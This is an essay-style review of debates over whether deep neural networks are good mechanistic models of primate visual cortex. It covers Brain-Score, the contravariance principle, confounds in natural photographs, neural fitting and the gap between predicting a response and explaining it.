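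Suppose another program looks up the answer in a huge table and also displays the lists that merge sort would have produced. A recording of the display would show the right intermediate steps in the right order. But changing a number on the display would not affect the answer, as it would halfway through a real merge sort. An observer has to interfere with the program or inspect its code to discover this causal difference.

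Recording from a brain area shows what activity occurs there but not how later areas use it. The four-branch network, for example, predicted activity in V1 to V4 well without reproducing the dependence of V4 activity on V1.

For a network fitted to brain recordings, the output also depends on what researchers recorded. If they train the network to predict V4, the output is V4's responses, and even a perfect score would show only that the network computes the same function from images to V4 responses as the brain.

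### Networks as hypotheses that data can refute

Schrimpf, DiCarlo and others behind Brain-Score think measurements can gradually narrow down the mechanism. In their 2020 article, Schrimpf and colleagues say a model of vision must take images or films as input, consist of parts that approximate neurons and are explicitly matched to brain areas, and be able to attempt the tasks that people and animals perform in experiments. They don't require a model to be simple or easy to understand, because they see no reason to expect that of the brain.

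Each of these commitments adds a test that the model could fail. A network might predict V1 well but fail on IT, or predict both and still make mistakes that people don't make. As researchers add experiments, fewer wrong models should pass them all. Schrimpf and colleagues also suggested adding experiments that stimulate or damage part of the brain, which would test causal organisation directly.

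This is a strong case for combining many kinds of measurement, but how well the benchmarks separate the candidate networks matters more than how many benchmarks there are. More recordings of responses to photographs may not help if the remaining networks all predict those responses equally well.

Schrimpf and colleagues also worried about overfitting, in which a model reproduces the benchmark data but fails on new neurons, people or images. They proposed limiting how often modellers could see their test scores, estimating how well the scores generalise, and continually adding benchmarks. They would be willing to declare success if a model fitted enough benchmarks and generalised to the newest one.

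Overfitting is a more pressing concern for neurally fitted networks because they are trained to reproduce recordings. The recordings used for training can't independently test the network as a hypothesis about the brain. Recordings made with another method are a better test, but the fine-tuned networks of Gokce and colleagues improved too little on these to distinguish one mechanism from another.

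### Hard tasks and few solutions

Philosophers of science have a related debate about when a model explains a system. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) traces it to Craver, who distinguished phenomenal models, which describe what a system does, from explanatory models, which identify the parts and organisation that produce the behaviour. Craver and Kaplan later proposed that a model explains only to the extent that it maps onto the mechanism. Cao and Yamins extended this requirement to allow for abstraction. On their view, a CNN can leave out spikes and cell chemistry and still be a mechanistic model of the ventral stream if it keeps the causally important features.

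Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend the claim that a CNN has kept the right features with a version of the "no-miracles" argument for scientific realism. There are vastly more ways to get the responses of IT neurons wrong than right. Yet networks trained only to recognise objects, without exposure to neural data, predicted those responses well. Untrained networks, shallower networks, other layers of the successful networks and even neurons from other brain areas all did worse. Cao and Yamins argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the successful networks shared nothing important with the brain.

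Cao and Yamins explain the similarity by what they call the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background. Far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories, so two systems that can do this are more likely to resemble each other. They acknowledge that the principle may fail in particular cases. Evolution could have produced one of several possible solutions by accident, or because of how brains develop, and a network trained on the same task might then find another.

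Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into mathematics in *Contravariance Theory*. Suppose two units in one network receive the sums *x* and *y*, while two units in another receive *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. A linear map converts one pair into the other. But each unit then sets negative sums to zero, which puts a bend in its output at the point where its sum crosses zero. The first network's outputs bend where *x* = 0 or *y* = 0, and the second's where *x* = −*y* or *x* = *y*. A linear map can stretch and mix outputs, but it can't move the bends. If two networks match linearly both before and after this step, their individual units must therefore match too, apart from scaling, as long as the later layers use those units. This gives a guarantee:

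share of units that match ≥ m / d

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number that any network of the same design must use in that layer to reach a given performance. If a task needs at least 300 of a layer's 400 units, at least 75% of them must match.

Another theorem applies to minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two such networks match linearly at their final layer, their earlier layers match too, except for rare combinations of weights. If this also held between networks and brains, a near-perfect match at a late stage would be good evidence about the steps leading up to it. That would largely answer the worry that very different networks can fit the brain equally well.

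These conditions are hard to meet, though. The guarantee weakens as the match becomes less exact, and current models leave much of the explainable variance in visual cortex unexplained. The theorems also apply only to networks built from the same kind of unit, so they don't rule out cases where one system multiplies two signals and another gets the same product by squaring and subtracting. Yamins and Nayebi say researchers still need to find out whether real networks and brains are close to minimal. They speculate that brains are, because redundancy wastes energy.

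Earlier results fit the principle reasonably well. Bertram and colleagues produced digit classifiers with equal accuracy but very different units, and recognising handwritten digits is an easy task. Repeating their experiment with a much harder task would test whether harder tasks allow fewer such differences.

The no-miracles argument is much weaker when researchers train a network on brain recordings, because a good prediction is then unsurprising. Cao and Yamins themselves make a similar distinction when they describe other researchers' network, which was fitted to the electrical behaviour of a single type of neuron, as "merely curve-fitting".

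The contravariance principle is more favourable to co-training. Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. By that definition, recognising objects and predicting V1 together is at least as hard as doing either alone, so the brain data can only reduce the number of possible solutions. In the mouse study, however, the V1 target may have excluded few of the networks that work differently from a brain, because a simple rule applied to pixels improved robustness about as much as V1 similarities did.

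### Confounds in natural photographs

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have made the most sustained case against inferring that a network is similar to the brain because it predicts brain activity. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their reply to commentaries on their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that natural photographs contain too many features that occur together. An animal's fur and its outline usually appear in the same picture, so a network that relies on texture could predict a brain area that responds to shape. This confound would give the network a high score even though it doesn't share the brain area's representation.

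As a remedy, they propose controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property while keeping others fixed and check whether the network and people respond in the same way. They want these experiments to be severe tests, meaning that a network would probably fail if the claim about it were false. They also point out that even if a network predicted every response perfectly, researchers would not know from that alone how it did so.

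One study they rely on, *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021), compared 14 CNNs with human fMRI data from three experiments, with six, ten and six participants. People viewed blocks of pictures from up to eight everyday categories, such as faces, cars and chairs. Some pictures were unaltered, while others contained only coarse or only fine detail, or had their contrast and brightness equalised. The third experiment also included nine categories of artificial objects. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam averaged the response to each category over a whole block to reduce noise, then measured representational similarity in V1 to V4 and in two higher regions that respond to objects.

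Earlier layers tended to match earlier visual areas, and later layers tended to match later ones. Depending on the type of image, this ordering was statistically significant in 8 to 13 of the 14 networks. But a network could have its layers in the right order without matching the brain closely. For everyday objects, several networks fully captured the arrangement of categories in the early visual areas, but none did so in the higher regions, where the best networks explained about 60% of the explainable variance. In those regions, for instance, the patterns for faces and bodies were very different, while in the networks' later layers they were similar.

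The networks did even worse on artificial objects. None fully captured the responses of V1 or V2, and all but one also failed to fully capture those of the higher regions. The recurrent network CORnet-S did no better than the others, and neither did a version of ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures to make it rely more on shape.

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam counted a network as fully capturing an area if its score was not significantly below the level of agreement between people. With only six or ten participants, the test can easily miss a real shortfall, so the failures in higher regions are more convincing than the successes in early ones. Eight categories also give only 28 pairwise distances to compare, and averaging over each category hides how the brain and the networks respond to individual images.

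Later work has changed the interpretation of the shortfall more than the finding itself. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared the networks' features without reweighting them. When Storrs and colleagues reweighted features, the match to human IT improved greatly, so some of the gap may come from features being in the wrong proportions rather than missing. Training still mattered, since trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Without reweighting, the gap persisted even in the newer networks that Höfling and colleagues tested in 2026.

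### Replies to Bowers

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering better ones. They also think that building separate models for separate phenomena would fragment the field. In their view, a scientific account of vision needs models that work on any image and a common way to compare those models.

Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning neural networks, and that it is useful but not necessary for a model to accept photographs as input. They point to JIM, a network that Hummel and Biederman built to recognise simple line drawings from their parts and the relations between those parts. JIM cannot process photographs, but it accounts for people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together, which they say current image classifiers do not.

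A model that handles only line drawings can isolate a principle, but testing it can't show that the principle is enough for ordinary vision. Researchers can test a network much more widely if it handles any photograph, though its success on photographs may have many causes.

The exchange also led to some agreement. DiCarlo and colleagues planned to add more comparisons with people to Brain-Score, including Baker and Elder's controlled study of how recognition depends on the arrangement of an object's parts. According to Bowers and colleagues, DiCarlo's group reported that some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data, whereas Baker and Elder had found that all four networks they tested failed. Bowers and colleagues welcomed the addition but want the benchmark to score how well a network reproduces the effect of each manipulation, not how accurate the network is overall. They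 are also building MindSet, their own collection of controlled tests.

Other commentators take positions in between. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive assessment methods are key to progress in deep learning*, accepts the criticisms of the networks and of how researchers assess them, but proposes a different remedy. Li and Mur (2023), in *Neural networks need real-world behavior*, support controlled behavioural experiments and suggest adding tasks closer to how people use object recognition in everyday life.

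Bowers and colleagues also criticised the experiment in which Sexton and Love replaced the activity of a network layer with activity derived from the brain. The replacement reduced the network's accuracy from about 80% to under 10% in one dataset, and from about 58% to under 2% in another. Bowers and colleagues added that a linear map could translate the brain's shape signals into the network's texture signals, and the network would then sometimes answer correctly even though the two representations differed. Intervening on a system is therefore informative about its organisation only if the intervention is precise enough to rule out such a translation.

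Fitting a network to recordings could make confounds a bigger problem, because training rewards any feature that helps predict the responses to the training images, whether or not the brain uses it. Sarch and colleagues faced this kind of confound when they could not separate a preference for nearness from a preference for people in their depth maps.

Some fitted networks have nevertheless done well on the kind of test that Bowers and colleagues ask for. Wang and colleagues fitted networks to mouse recordings, and St-Yves and colleagues fitted them to human recordings. Both sets of networks learned only from natural scenes but also predicted responses to artificial patterns, which makes it less likely that they rely on accidental properties of natural images. But even a controlled experiment can't distinguish two algorithms that produce identical responses if it varies only the image.

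### Training conditions and the limits of regression scores

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that maximising regression scores may not identify good models of the brain. One concern is that the readout is flexible, so a layer with many varied features has an advantage whatever process produced them. *Contravariance Theory* rejects the idea that a large number of dimensions could explain the networks' success, because different brain areas tend to match different layers in the right order. But Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that order even in networks that captured higher areas poorly, so the order is evidence of only a broad resemblance.

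If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the problem is worst for fitted networks, because they are trained to maximise the regression score or something close to it. Choosing the best-scoring network from a collection also optimises the score, but much more weakly than adjusting millions of weights to raise it.

Linsley, Serre and colleagues accept that networks can be good models of vision but think that the usual training makes them worse. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 IT sites in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but one monkey saw each photograph at 256 positions and the other at 49. The neurons therefore responded to one part of the photograph at a time, and their responses mapped which parts excited them.

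Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons less well. A possible reason, based on the maps, is that the neurons responded to faces, other objects and the context around faces, while the best-fitting units in one highly accurate network responded strongly to the background. Training without labels, on more internet images or for adversarial robustness did not solve the problem.

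Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that uses about 200,000 ImageNet pictures on which people had marked the parts they found important for recognising the object. Each network learns to classify the images and to rely on parts similar to those people marked. An extra loss term compares people's marks with a map of the pixels that most affect the network's decision. The harmonised networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks in all three sets of recordings.

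This is good evidence that human behaviour can improve a model of IT, because the harmonised networks were not trained on the neurons they predicted. The evidence is narrow, though. There were only 28 photographs, and the electrodes were in regions that respond strongly to faces, so the method might help less elsewhere in IT.

Linsley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. Networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half the variance, but predictions worsened at higher accuracies. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that exceeds human accuracy on one version of ImageNet, was no better aligned with IT than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

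Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks and found that neural scores levelled off instead of falling. Published networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, so some of the decline in their scores may come from other changes in how engineers build and train them. Both groups agree that better object recognition no longer brings much better prediction of the brain.

The two groups disagree more about behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks' mistakes kept becoming more like those of primates as training increased, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks increasingly relied on different parts of an image than people do. Both could be true, since a network can learn to make similar mistakes to primates for different reasons.

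Linsley and colleagues conclude that vision scientists should design training around biological vision instead of internet images and engineering benchmarks. In the exchange over Bowers's article, Linsley and Serre argued for training images closer to what people see. Neural fitting can be seen as a shortcut to the same end, because adult brain responses already reflect a lifetime of such experience. But the recordings show only how that experience shaped responses to the pictures shown during recording. A network could learn to reproduce those responses and still generalise differently from a person.

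Fitted networks can provide more independent evidence when they are tested on a different kind of data from the kind used to train them. Networks trained with the harmonizer were fitted to human behaviour, so IT recordings could serve as a test. Behaviour can likewise be used to test networks trained on IT. When Dapello and colleagues aligned a network with macaque IT, its agreement with human behaviour improved, which is more informative than a better prediction of IT would have been. The behavioural gains in the EEG and fMRI studies by Lu and colleagues were much less reliable.

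### Predicting a response and explaining it

Researchers can use a neurally fitted network to choose images for an experiment, estimate what a neuron prefers or search for stimuli that would take years to test in an animal, even if the network doesn't share the brain's intermediate steps. Similarly, sailors can use a table of past tides to predict next week's high water without considering the Moon. But the table doesn't explain the tides, and sailors couldn't use it to predict how they would change if the Moon moved farther away.

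Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that predictive accuracy trades off against understanding. Cao and Yamins give an example from V1. A classic model describes each neuron with a short Gabor formula, from which a scientist can see what happens if the preferred angle changes. CNNs predict V1 more accurately in the studies Cao and Yamins cite, but nobody can reduce them to such a formula. But the trade-off is not inevitable, since Yerxa and colleagues later found that hand-built filters predicted V1 better than several learned networks did.

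Cao and Yamins think a complicated network can still help us understand a brain area in another way, by showing why the area responds as it does. If networks develop IT-like features whenever they learn to recognise objects, the demands of recognition help explain why IT has those features. This is the "why" part of an explanation at Marr's computational level.

A response-optimised network can show a brain region's preference in detail, but not why the region has it. The network that Khosla and Wehbe trained on the fusiform face area prefers faces because the recorded voxels did. A co-trained network is harder to interpret because any feature might come from the image task, the recordings or both. Comparing it with a network trained on the task alone would show which features depend on the brain data.

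Explaining how the brain produces a response requires evidence about its causal organisation, and fitted networks could help to provide it. In the model that Seeliger and colleagues trained on fMRI, each stage stands for a brain area and feeds the next. Researchers could silence part of such a model's V1 stage, predict which responses in later areas would change and by how much, and compare the predictions with the effect of inactivating the same part of V1 in an animal. Correctly predicting a general drop in activity would be weak evidence, because the researchers built the connections from V1 into the model. If the model also correctly predicted which neurons lost their responses, and to which images, it would have captured something about the brain's causal organisation that its training recordings did not contain.
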